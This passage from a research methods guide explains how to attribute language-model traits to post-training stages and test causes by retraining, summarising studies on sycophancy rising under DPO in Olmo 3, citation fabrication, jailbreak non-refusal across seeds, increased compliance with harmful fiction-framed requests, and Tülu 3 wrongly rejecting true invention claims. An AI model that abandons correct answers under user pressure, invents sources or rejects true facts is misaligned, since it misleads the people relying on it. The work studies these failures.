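Multiplying the odds by a given factor adds fewer percentage points as the rate approaches 100%. When the base rate is 30%, SFT raises it to 81%, leaving later stages little room to raise it further. None of these scales is correct, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing the results. Percentage points are easier to explain, while log-odds are better for comparing lineages that start at very different rates. Shares stop making sense when effects cancel, because the total can be close to zero. For a mixed trait, the key should list the effects instead of shares.

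The published intervals compare each stage with the base model, not with its parent. They run from 5.46 to 18.43 for SFT and from 9.32 to 31.35 for DPO. We can't tell from their overlap whether DPO had an effect, because both estimates use the same base models, so their errors are related. The DPO entry needs an interval for the direct comparison with SFT, where the odds ratio is about 1.7.

### Length, a failed prediction and an odd base model

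A longer answer has more room for invented sources, so one of Naboulsi's prompts asked for a long answer without mentioning citations, while another asked for at least two citations. In the post-trained checkpoints, the fabrication rate was 28.4 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked for a long answer. The gap was 12.6 points under the original checking procedure, which accepted some invented citations as real.

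So asking for citations has a larger effect than asking for longer answers. But the control compares prompts given to the same post-trained checkpoints, so it can't show how much of the rise from the base model to the SFT checkpoint came from longer answers.

Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to have memorized the real citation and might be most likely to make one up. The study didn't find this. The odds ratio for the extra rise per stage was 1.09, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.21. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B. That raised the chance to 83%, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction. A key based on these results should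 record a broad rise in fabrication, without a special entry for obscure sources.

In the enlarged set, one base model, Qwen2.5 72B, fabricated more often when asked for citations than under a neutral prompt. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why. The other three base models fabricated less often when asked, mostly because they stopped citing. Adding Qwen2.5 72B shrank the average fall among base models from 8.3 points to 1.8, so an average across families can hide what happened in each. Stage effects in a key should therefore come from comparisons within one lineage. The key also shouldn't list post-training as having introduced the trait in Qwen2.5 72B, even if the average suggests it did.

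Partway through the job, the share of citations that the judge model labelled as fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. If Naboulsi had judged the checkpoints in order of training, this drift could have looked like a difference between training stages. A test found no sign that it affected some stages more than others. Shuffling the answers from all checkpoints before judging them is an easy precaution.

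### Values and the size of a "minimal" change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained their own models and, during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. They had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Their "drift magnitude" is the change in one of these probabilities from the start of a training stage to its end, which is the same as the stage effect.

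SFT had a large effect, and its direction depended on the data. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral answer by 38 points. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. These shifts matched the responses in each dataset, as 72% of the sampled WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

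Bhatia and colleagues then applied DPO and two other preference-training methods, PPO and SimPO, using popular preference datasets. They conclude that this stage caused minimal changes or none. But on one of those datasets, support for climate action rose 20 points under PPO and 27 points under SimPO. Both rises are larger than the 15-point shift from SFT on Alpaca, although they concern a different topic. With a 5-point minimum, the key would list several of these effects as changes. The claim that SFT sets values and preference training doesn't change them is therefore too strong, though SFT produced the largest and fastest shifts.

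The preference data may explain why DPO usually did little. The chosen and rejected responses in those datasets mostly expressed similar values, so they provided little signal for changing the model's values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO training that favored the supportive responses raised support for immigration by 53 points. SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO had almost no effect.

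SFT always came first in these experiments, so later stages had to overcome whatever SFT had established. Liu, Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by using balanced data in every stage before the last. Their models usually entered the final stage with no strong preference for either group's values, which makes that stage's effect easier to see.

### Which stage reduces output diversity?

Post-trained models give less varied answers than their base models, but researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that diversity in story writing dropped most at DPO, while Dang and colleagues traced a loss of diversity in reasoning to SFT. Guo, Shang and Clavel found that SFT had little effect on diversity.

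*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, suggests that such results can all be right for the models they came from. The study sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and mainly measured semantic diversity, the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the diversity remaining at each checkpoint as a percentage of the base model's, calculated from the study's reported drops in diversity.

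| Branch of Olmo 3 7B | Base | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 100 | 38 | Not used | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 100 | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |

SFT removed most of the diversity in the Think branch and left little for DPO to remove, while in the Instruct branch DPO removed 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the SFT data, since two models wrote the Think responses and the Instruct responses came from a broader range of sources. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because the two branches entered DPO with different amounts of diversity.

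The study lists Instruct SFT as a loss of 38 points, measured from the base model. Measured from its actual parent, Think SFT, its effect was

E(Instruct SFT) = 62 − 38 = +24 points

Someone who attributed the loss of diversity to Instruct SFT would agree with the published figure but have the wrong stage. The correct effects along the Instruct branch, in order, are −62, +24, −23 and −5, for a total loss of 66.

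The choice of measure can also reverse a label. On creative-writing prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while lexical diversity, which counts distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The finished model's stories were therefore more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. During the last stage of Think training, semantic diversity rose slightly on most tasks and lexical diversity fell on nearly all of them. Parikh's answers are a different case because a one-word reply leaves no room for varied phrasing.

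Some diversity is lost because the model stops giving wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On IFEval, 83% of the fall in diversity remained, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. "SFT reduced diversity" could therefore mean that a model became more repetitive or that it made fewer mistakes, so the key has to record which answers the measure included.

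### Completing and freezing the key

A key that contains only large changes would reward someone who always expects one, so it should include stages that did not change a trait. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a model of risky choice to the decisions of Olmo 3 checkpoints and found no systematic change from DPO or RLVR in either the Think or the Instruct branch, which makes these stages candidates. However, some of the fitted values for the Think models are exactly 1,000, which looks like an upper limit, and a value already at its limit can't show a further rise. The key should label a stage "no change" only if the probe could have detected a change there.

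Each entry then records the trait, the exact probe and prompt format, the lineage and model size, the rate at every checkpoint, each stage effect with its interval, and the resulting labels. If two stages have effects too close to rank, the entry should list both as acceptable answers for which stage changed the trait most. Before anyone guesses, the researcher saves the file and publishes its hash, as Naboulsi did with the 900 questions. Naboulsi later had to replace 45 of them, and kept the original file alongside the amended one so readers could compare them.

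## Testing the cause by retraining

A stage effect identifies the training stage at which a trait changed, but not the cause, because a stage combines several ingredients. In DPO, the cause could be the training objective, the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, or the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples.

To separate them, a researcher can return to the parent checkpoint and train a second child with one ingredient changed:

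effect of the ingredient = r(child trained with it) − r(child trained without it)

The two child models share a parent checkpoint, so nothing they inherited can explain the difference between them. Chance could still explain it, so the researcher also needs to know how much the rate varies when the training recipe stays the same. Even a clear result reveals little about the model's internals, because training can make a behavior rarer either by removing the mechanism behind it or by making the model use that mechanism less, as Wang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026).

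### The rise in sycophancy during Olmo 3's DPO stage

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) first located a change in Olmo 3 7B Instruct and then retrained the model many times to explain it. In their probe, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and the user then objects. They measure sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

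The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 of its checkpoints had answered correctly, so every checkpoint started from a correct answer. Only 1,032 of the 14,042 questions in the benchmark met that condition, so the set leans toward easy ones. Each question came with 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." Six further challenges named a specific wrong option.

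| Challenge | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no alternative (11 versions) | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Names a wrong option (6 versions) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |

On the main probe, DPO raised the rate by 19.1 points, and RLVR left it almost unchanged. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT checkpoint already gave in nearly every time, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. Blank and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their results, because models mostly keep the same rank order under both kinds of challenge. But an answer key built on challenges that name a wrong option would not show the rise at DPO.

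### Retraining on parts of the data

Olmo 3's DPO data for this branch has three parts. About 125,000 pairs come from delta learning, a method that always treats a larger model's response as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, with no judge. The two models were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, as in the Think branch. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. Ai2 combined the first two kinds because Ettinger and colleagues found that they improved different benchmarks.

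Blank and colleagues trained new models from the same SFT checkpoint, using Ai2's DPO settings for the DPO runs:

| Training applied to the SFT checkpoint | Rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the published data | 31.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs, with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

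(The main text of the paper gives 35% for the delta-learning run, and its full results give 38.1%.)

Training on the GPT-judged pairs produced 45% of the original rise, while training on the delta-learning pairs produced a larger rise than the original. Both runs used DPO on a similar number of pairs, so the objective alone can't explain the difference.

Reversing the labels is a more tightly controlled test because it changes only the direction of the preference, keeping the same prompts, responses and objective. The rate dropped from 38.1% to 0.6%, well below the SFT checkpoint's. But the reversed training also lowered the model's accuracy on the full MMLU test to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original labels, partly because it wrote long answers that ran out of space before giving a letter. In the sycophancy test, it still gave a readable letter after almost every challenge, so missing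 answers don't explain the 0.6%.

The SFT run tests whether the model learned sycophancy just by imitating the chosen responses. It produced 46% of the rise, so imitation seems to explain some of the effect, but the contrast with the rejected responses adds a lot. This comparison is less controlled than the label reversal because SFT used a learning rate five times as high.

Training with six other objectives that use both good and bad responses (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) gave rates between 32.4% and 44.5%, so DPO is not special among them. The highest rate, from APO-Down, is unreliable because nearly half of that model's replies to the challenges contained no readable letter.

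### What the teachers pass on

A teacher here is a model that writes responses used to train another model, the student. To test how much the choice of teachers matters, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the delta-learning prompts, then trained 15 new students on different pairings of these teachers.

They predicted each student's sycophancy from its teachers' own rates on the same probe, using

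ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C is the rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen responses and s_R is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected responses. The formula follows from how DPO works. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the student can fit the labels by favoring text that the first model is more likely to write than the second. The ratio of the two sycophancy rates is a rough stand-in for that difference.

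Qwen3-32B changed its answer in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%, a ratio of about 22.5. Their student changed its answer in 38.1%. Exaggerating the difference between the teachers could produce a rate that high, but simple copying would not. Across the runs, the formula explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

That correlation has a competing explanation. Larger models in these families are usually more sycophantic, so the formula also tends to track the difference in size or ability. In only two of the pairings did the smaller teacher have the higher rate:

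| Teacher of chosen responses | Teacher of rejected responses | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |

With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic model wrote the chosen responses, as the formula predicts. But with the Qwen3 teachers, it became much more sycophantic when the larger model wrote them, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic. The experiments therefore show convincingly that the pairing of teachers matters, but they are less conclusive about whether the cause is the teachers' sycophancy or some other difference between larger and smaller models.

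### Training data that looks harmless

Reading the preference data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs contain more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None showed the model abandoning a right answer. They also had a judge model score how strongly each response endorsed the user's position. About 6% of both chosen and rejected responses endorsed it. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

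Filtering didn't reduce sycophancy much either, even when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs with a method that finds examples pushing the model's activations in the same direction as DPO had. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs ranked this way had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. Sycophancy rose with the amount of data. Random samples of 10,000, 50,000 and 75,000 delta-learning pairs gave rates of 14.3%, 27.3% and 31.1%, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole set.

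Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, help explain how such a signal can arise. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of one teacher's responses and p_r of the other's. If the first teacher writes all the chosen responses and the second all the rejected ones, someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen response with accuracy

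1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, even if bullet points are unrelated to quality. More data doesn't weaken this shortcut, because every pair has the same bias. With many teachers, the one that uses more bullet points will sometimes write the rejected response, so the bias partly cancels out.

Curci and colleagues tested this with DPO on the OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint. The original data, from many models, raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while datasets that each came from one pair of teachers lowered it by 0.1 points on average. But they measured benchmark scores and visible style, so their work doesn't identify which features caused the sycophancy in Olmo 3.

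Individual examples sometimes explain a trait well. Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the chosen response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, and then tested targeted changes to the data. A researcher can't assume in advance that a trait will have this kind of source.

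### The same method with the opposite effect

In Tülu 3 8B, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO, from 11.4% to 7.0%, and was 5.3% after RLVR. Tülu 3's preference data came from a pool of models and a GPT judge scored it, much like the less harmful half of Olmo 3's data.

Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and DPO prompts but replaced the responses, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen ones and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. The sycophancy rate rose to 27.0%, and to 28.6% when they instead trained the same checkpoint on Olmo 3's DPO data. DPO from the same checkpoint lowered sycophancy by 4.4 points with one dataset and raised it by 15.6 points with another.

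The evidence therefore supports only the claim that DPO favoring Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's made two 7–8B models more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected, not that DPO causes sycophancy in general. A guesser who has learned that DPO makes models sycophantic would be right about Olmo 3 but wrong about the official Tülu 3.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used other probes and reached a different conclusion about Olmo 3 in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

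Olmo 3 7B's score on the benchmark closest to Blank and colleagues' probe rose from 60.5% after SFT to 63.8% after DPO. The user in that benchmark argues for a different answer to mathematics and medical questions in four increasingly forceful ways. This stronger pressure may explain the small rise, since Olmo's response to challenges that name a wrong option also barely changed. On a benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, RLVR produced the largest post-training increase in Olmo 3, 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 from DPO. Sycophancy therefore needs several entries in the key, as evaluation awareness does.

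Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. Their scores support a claim about timing for the traits they measured, but they did no retraining. They also compared the training data with an internal direction associated with sycophancy. SFT and preference examples scored similarly on average, but Olmo 3 saw about 17 times as many SFT examples, which they interpret as greater exposure during SFT. The number of examples is a weak guide to their effect, because 75,000 preference pairs were enough to reproduce the DPO rise that Blank and colleagues measured.

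### Arrival and origin

A trait's arrival is the stage at which it entered the lineage under study. Its origin is the process that first produced it, possibly in a teacher model. Frontier models wrote much of the SFT data that Yang and colleagues examined, and those models had probably been through preference training themselves. If that training made a teacher flatter its users, and a student learned flattery from the teacher's responses, the student's checkpoints would show that the trait arrived at SFT but not that preference training had created it.

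Even when it is clear how a behavior reached a model, its origin may not be. Much of Olmo 3's extra sycophancy arrived during DPO, through responses from two Qwen models. It is unknown how Qwen3-32B became more sycophantic than Qwen3-0.6B, and outsiders can't compare the larger model with its base, which hasn't been released. Similarly, Olmo's mentions of possible tests entered its SFT data through DeepSeek R1's responses.

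Retraining the student can establish how it acquired a trait. If the trait disappears when a different teacher writes the responses, the first teacher's responses were necessary in that recipe. Establishing the trait's origin would require the same kind of experiment on the teacher's own lineage. The answer key should therefore record how the student acquired the trait, and list an origin only where the teacher's developer has documented one. If the key doesn't separate the two, a guesser who answers "preference training" for a trait the student acquired at SFT could be wrong about the student but right about its teacher.

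### Tracing a behavior to SFT examples with SURF and TURF

Retraining on every possible subset would take too much compute, so a researcher first needs a candidate subset. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) presents two tools for finding one. SURF searches for unwanted behavior using only a model's replies, and TURF looks for the source of that behavior in the training data. The paper applies TURF to Tülu 3's public SFT data.

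SURF starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round:

1. It draws up to five attributes for each of about 360 new prompts, and a language model writes the prompts to match.
2. The target model answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the failure.
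3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases and gives more weight to the attributes that appear in them, so the next round concentrates on similar prompts.

The scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers typically run 15 searches in parallel because each one tends to settle on different failures.

TURF takes one of those failures and works backward. Before any search, a language model describes every prompt and every response in the training data with ten short attributes each, and TURF groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. It then proceeds as follows:

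1. One judge describes the bad response without knowing what was wrong with it. A second judge, which does know, picks the attributes most responsible for the failure.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are most similar to each of these.
3. It counts which kinds of prompt those training responses were answering.
4. It compares the counts with the attributes of the prompt that caused the failure. The attribute with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

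Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded prompts that didn't ask for any. TURF linked this to elaborate vocabulary, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model seems to have learned that formal language signals a request for code.

In another case, Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The SFT data contains about 250 examples in which a user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, and the response corrects the mistake. These examples come from CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back. The model had apparently learned to reject any question that asks when someone invented something.

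Murray and colleagues tested the second explanation by training models on different mixtures. Removing false-invention examples or adding examples that accept true inventions made the model reject fewer true facts. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot had the same effect, which suggests that the false-invention examples and the rest of CoCoNot reinforced each other. In every version, the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

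They ran a similar test on Tülu 3's habit of ending answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in over 100,000 training examples. When they removed it from the SFT data, the trained models never used it, so pretraining alone is not enough to cause the habit.

The explanation for "elucidate" rests on correlation, since these retraining experiments concern the other two patterns. Changing the prompt takes less compute than retraining but tests a different claim. Tülu 3 often used SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and sometimes made up its results. In the training data, SymPy use was associated with mathematical formatting. Adding such formatting to ordinary questions increased the model's use of SymPy by 50%. This confirms that the formatting triggers SymPy use in the finished model, but retraining is still necessary to confirm which data taught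 the model to respond this way.

TURF also searches only SFT data, so it can't identify DPO or RLVR as the source of a behavior. Murray and colleagues followed three SFT-related behaviors through Tülu 3's later checkpoints and found that DPO and RLVR sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, with no clear pattern. A researcher should therefore first measure how each training stage affects a trait, and use TURF only if the trait changed during SFT.

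An outsider can run SURF on a closed model, but not TURF. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Tülu 3's invention examples suggest one plausible explanation, but nobody outside Anthropic can search Haiku's training data to check it.

### How much a new seed changes

Training twice with the same recipe gives different models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models five times each, changing only the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could be 0.73 or 0.82.

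The usual margin of error doesn't cover variation between training runs, because it describes how much the rate would vary with another sample of answers from the same model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used reruns with new seeds as the control condition and found roughly twice as much variation from training as from sampling. Blank and colleagues' reported margins, usually under one point, cover only sampling. Their main effects are probably too large and too consistent across runs to be due to the seed, but some of the smaller differences between teacher pairs could be.

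*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured seed variation on a larger scale. The researchers took 1-billion-parameter base models pretrained on 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining seeds for each mixture. They then gave every base model the same SFT and DPO with two post-training seeds, producing 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, which gave a non-refusal rate for every prompt. The table shows how closely these rates matched between pairs of models, after a correction for sampling noise.

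| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data and seed | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed affected which prompts a model failed to refuse much more than changing the post-training seed, which had barely any effect. Using different pretraining data as well added little to the difference.

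The overall rate behaved differently, with the data mixture accounting for about 49% of its variation between models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. A pattern across prompts can therefore be stable while the overall rate shifts. An answer key for one released lineage describes only one pretraining run, and a model from another run on the same data might have had a different rate and failed on different prompts.

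### When the suspected cause is pretraining

Rerunning pretraining is usually too expensive, but a researcher can swap the fine-tuning data between two base models and see whether a trait follows the model or the data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. One such bias is giving a different answer when the same choice is reworded. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

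The resulting models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. A standard measure of group separation was 0.104 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.028 when they were grouped by instruction dataset. Fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped more clearly by base model. This is good evidence that the overall pattern of biases depends more on the base model than on the instruction data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture.

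The study also shows a risk of retraining with a method that uses less compute. Itzhak and colleagues checked that their LoRA models achieved at least 85% of the original models' improvement on MMLU, but the average bias scores of the LoRA models correlated only moderately with those of the original models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A researcher who substitutes such a method should check that it reproduces the trait itself, because a similar benchmark score doesn't guarantee that.

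### The cheapest useful retraining

The choice of experiment depends on the suspected cause. Each comparison below starts from the same parent as the published recipe, except the last.

| Suspected cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| The teachers | Keep the prompts and objective, and use responses from other models |
| The direction of the preference | Swap the chosen and rejected labels |
| Learning from a contrast | Replace DPO with SFT on the chosen responses |
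| One dataset | Replace it with the same number of neutral examples |
| The base model | Apply the same training data to a different base |

For a DPO effect, swapping labels or training on a subset takes the fewest resources because the researcher can reuse published responses. The runs can also be small. Blank and colleagues reproduced the rise in Olmo 3 with about 75,000 pairs, under a third of the full dataset. Curci and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reran DPO from the OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint with about 1.2% of the pairs altered to give the model a preference for mentioning Italian food. A researcher should use the smallest released model that shows the effect and limit the causal claim to that size.

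The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between seeds. Suppose the measured rate has a standard deviation of s across reruns of the same recipe. With K control runs and one altered run, the altered rate has to differ from the control average by about

t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

where t is the usual 95% multiplier for estimating s from K runs. With three controls, t is 4.3. If s is 2 points, the difference has to exceed about 10 points. Three altered runs instead of one would lower the threshold to about 4.5 points, if both recipes vary equally.

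The smallest adequate design for detecting a large effect has three controls and one altered run. The released child can serve as one of the controls if the researcher uses the developer's code and settings and the reruns give rates similar to its own. The researcher then needs three new training runs, two that repeat the published recipe with new seeds and one that changes the suspected ingredient. Label reversal changed Olmo 3's rate by 37.5 points, which this design would probably have been enough to detect.

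If the altered run passes the threshold, the researcher can add a cause to the stage label. For Olmo 3, "DPO amplified sycophantic agreement" would become "DPO amplified sycophantic agreement because of which responses it favored". To name the teachers as the cause, the researcher would need one more altered run, with different models writing the responses to the same prompts.

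## Running the blind test

Once the answer key is frozen, the blind test checks whether a guesser who sees only a model's outputs names the same stages as the key. The guesser can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier, but must be separate from the organizer, because whoever built the key already knows the answers. The organizer holds the labelled checkpoints and the key, and the guesser receives only what the organizer provides.

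The test runs in this order:

1. The organizer freezes the traits, the probes and the key.
2. For each item, the organizer chooses which checkpoints' outputs the guesser will see.
3. The organizer removes anything that directly identifies a checkpoint and gives each set of outputs a random code.
4. The organizer mixes in control items, for which the correct answer is that no stage changed the trait.
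5. The guesser gives a probability for each stage, with "cannot tell" as a further option.
6. The organizer saves every answer and only then reveals the labels. Later changes of mind don't count.

### What the guesser sees

An item can take any of three forms:

| Outputs shown | Question for the guesser | Closest real situation |
|---|---|---|
| One final model | Which stage changed the trait most? | A single closed product |
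| Two adjacent checkpoints | Which kind of training came between them? | Rare outside open releases |
| Two endpoints with hidden stages between them | Which hidden stage made the change? | Two dated API snapshots |

A guesser who sees only the final model can't compare its rate with an earlier one, so the possible answers have to include "already in the base model".

The easiest item compares two adjacent checkpoints, because the difference between them is the effect of a single stage. But a guesser can identify the stage without considering the trait. If only one set of replies rambles, it probably came from a base model, which would make the stage in between SFT. This kind of item can show whether SFT, DPO and RLVR have recognizable effects, but a good score doesn't show that anyone can divide a larger change among several stages.

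A guesser given only two endpoints sees the total change but not the steps. Two stages, DPO and RLVR, separate Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint from its final model. Four stages separate Olmo 3's base model from its final Instruct model, because the Instruct branch went through Think SFT first. If the aim is to judge claims about closed models, most items should pair endpoints like these. Two snapshots of a closed product may also have different base models, so a few items should pair checkpoints from different lineages and offer "different base model" as an answer.

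### Removing give-aways

Replies that name the model or its developer are the most obvious problem. Replacing the name with a blank still leaves a clue, because some checkpoints name themselves more often than others. It's safer to drop any prompt that produces such a reply, and to drop it for every checkpoint.

Thinking tags would immediately identify Olmo 3's Think branch, so the organizer can keep only the final reply, which is also closer to what many closed products show. Template markers, file names, timestamps and file order can also reveal a label.

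The writing itself can also reveal which checkpoint produced it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, write short stories. When scored by a trained model from the same family, the stories became more predictable from base to SFT to DPO on all ten prompts. When scored by a model from the other family, the trained checkpoints' stories were also less surprising per token than the base model's, by 7.0–9.2% for OLMo 2 and 24–25% for Zephyr. A guesser with access to any open model could therefore use predictability to recognize a base model without looking at the trait. The narrow ranges suggest that an outside model would have much more trouble separating SFT from DPO this way.

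Removing that clue would mean rewriting every reply, which would also destroy legitimate evidence. Outsiders can use the same clue on a closed model, so it is better to leave it in and measure how much it helps. The organizer can prepare two versions of each item, one with the full replies and one with only the scores, which record whether the trait appeared in each reply. If guessers do well only with the full replies, their success depends on wording or content beyond the trait itself.

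When the guesser is a language model, the organizer should also show each pair in both orders. Nik Khah found that training made models' judgments depend more on a story's length and on which story came first, and a model comparing two checkpoints could have the same weakness.

### Collecting the answers

The form should ask the guesser to give each answer a probability, with the total adding up to 100%, because naming a single stage doesn't show how sure the guesser was. Any probability the guesser declines to assign to the other answers goes to "cannot tell". This differs from "no change", which is a claim about the model and can be wrong.

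The guesser should fill in the form twice. The first time, the guesser knows only the trait, the probe and the list of possible stages. The second time, the guesser has seen the outputs. An answer sheet for an item with DPO and RLVR hidden between the endpoints might look like this:

| Answer | Before the outputs | After the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 1% |
| DPO | 40% | 50% |
| RLVR | 30% | 25% |
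| Cannot tell | 20% | 24% |

The outputs convinced this imaginary guesser that the trait had changed, but helped much less in telling the two stages apart, raising the ratio of DPO to RLVR only from 4:3 to 2:1. If the organizer collected only the second column, a correct answer of "DPO" would look like a successful inference from the outputs, even though the guesser already favored DPO before seeing them.

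It is also useful for the guesser to explain each answer in a sentence. "The later model gives in only when the user sounds annoyed" refers to something in the outputs, while "preference training makes models agreeable" is a general belief that the guesser could have applied to any model.

### Controls for false alarms

In the simplest control, the organizer samples one checkpoint twice and presents the two sets of replies as if they came from different models, so the correct answer is "no change". Richter, He and colleagues (2025) used this control on a statistical test for changes in toxicity in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They sampled three open models twice with different random seeds, and the test wrongly reported a change in fewer than 5% of runs.

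A human or language-model guesser has no such guarantee, so the organizer needs enough duplicates to estimate the false-alarm rate. Suppose a guesser names a stage for 4 of 20 duplicates. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of four or more false alarms would be less than 2%, so this guesser probably reports nonexistent changes more than 5% of the time.

The other control pairs a released checkpoint with a rerun of the same recipe under a new seed. The two models differ, but no training stage separates them, so naming a stage is a mistake. This control is harder than a duplicate because the models have real, small differences in rate or style. The organizer can reuse the control runs from the retraining experiments.

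Reruns also already exist for the mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) note in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that Ai2 released this stage under three seeds. They compared the probabilities that two of these runs gave to documents absent from training. The average difference was close to zero, though individual documents varied. This is reassuring for text probabilities, but a behavioral trait could vary more.

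### A guesser that has read the results

A language model may have been trained on the studies used to build the answer key. If it recognizes Olmo 3 and recalls that sycophancy rose during DPO, it can answer correctly without inferring anything from the outputs. People who follow the field have the same advantage, though it's easier to ask them what they have read.

Answers given before the guesser sees the outputs reveal some of this knowledge, but only if the form names the lineage. Otherwise, the guesser may recognize the model from its replies and then recall the result. The organizer can therefore ask at the end which model family each item came from and report the recognized items separately. If the guesser is a language model, it should have no web access, and the organizer should log its tool calls.

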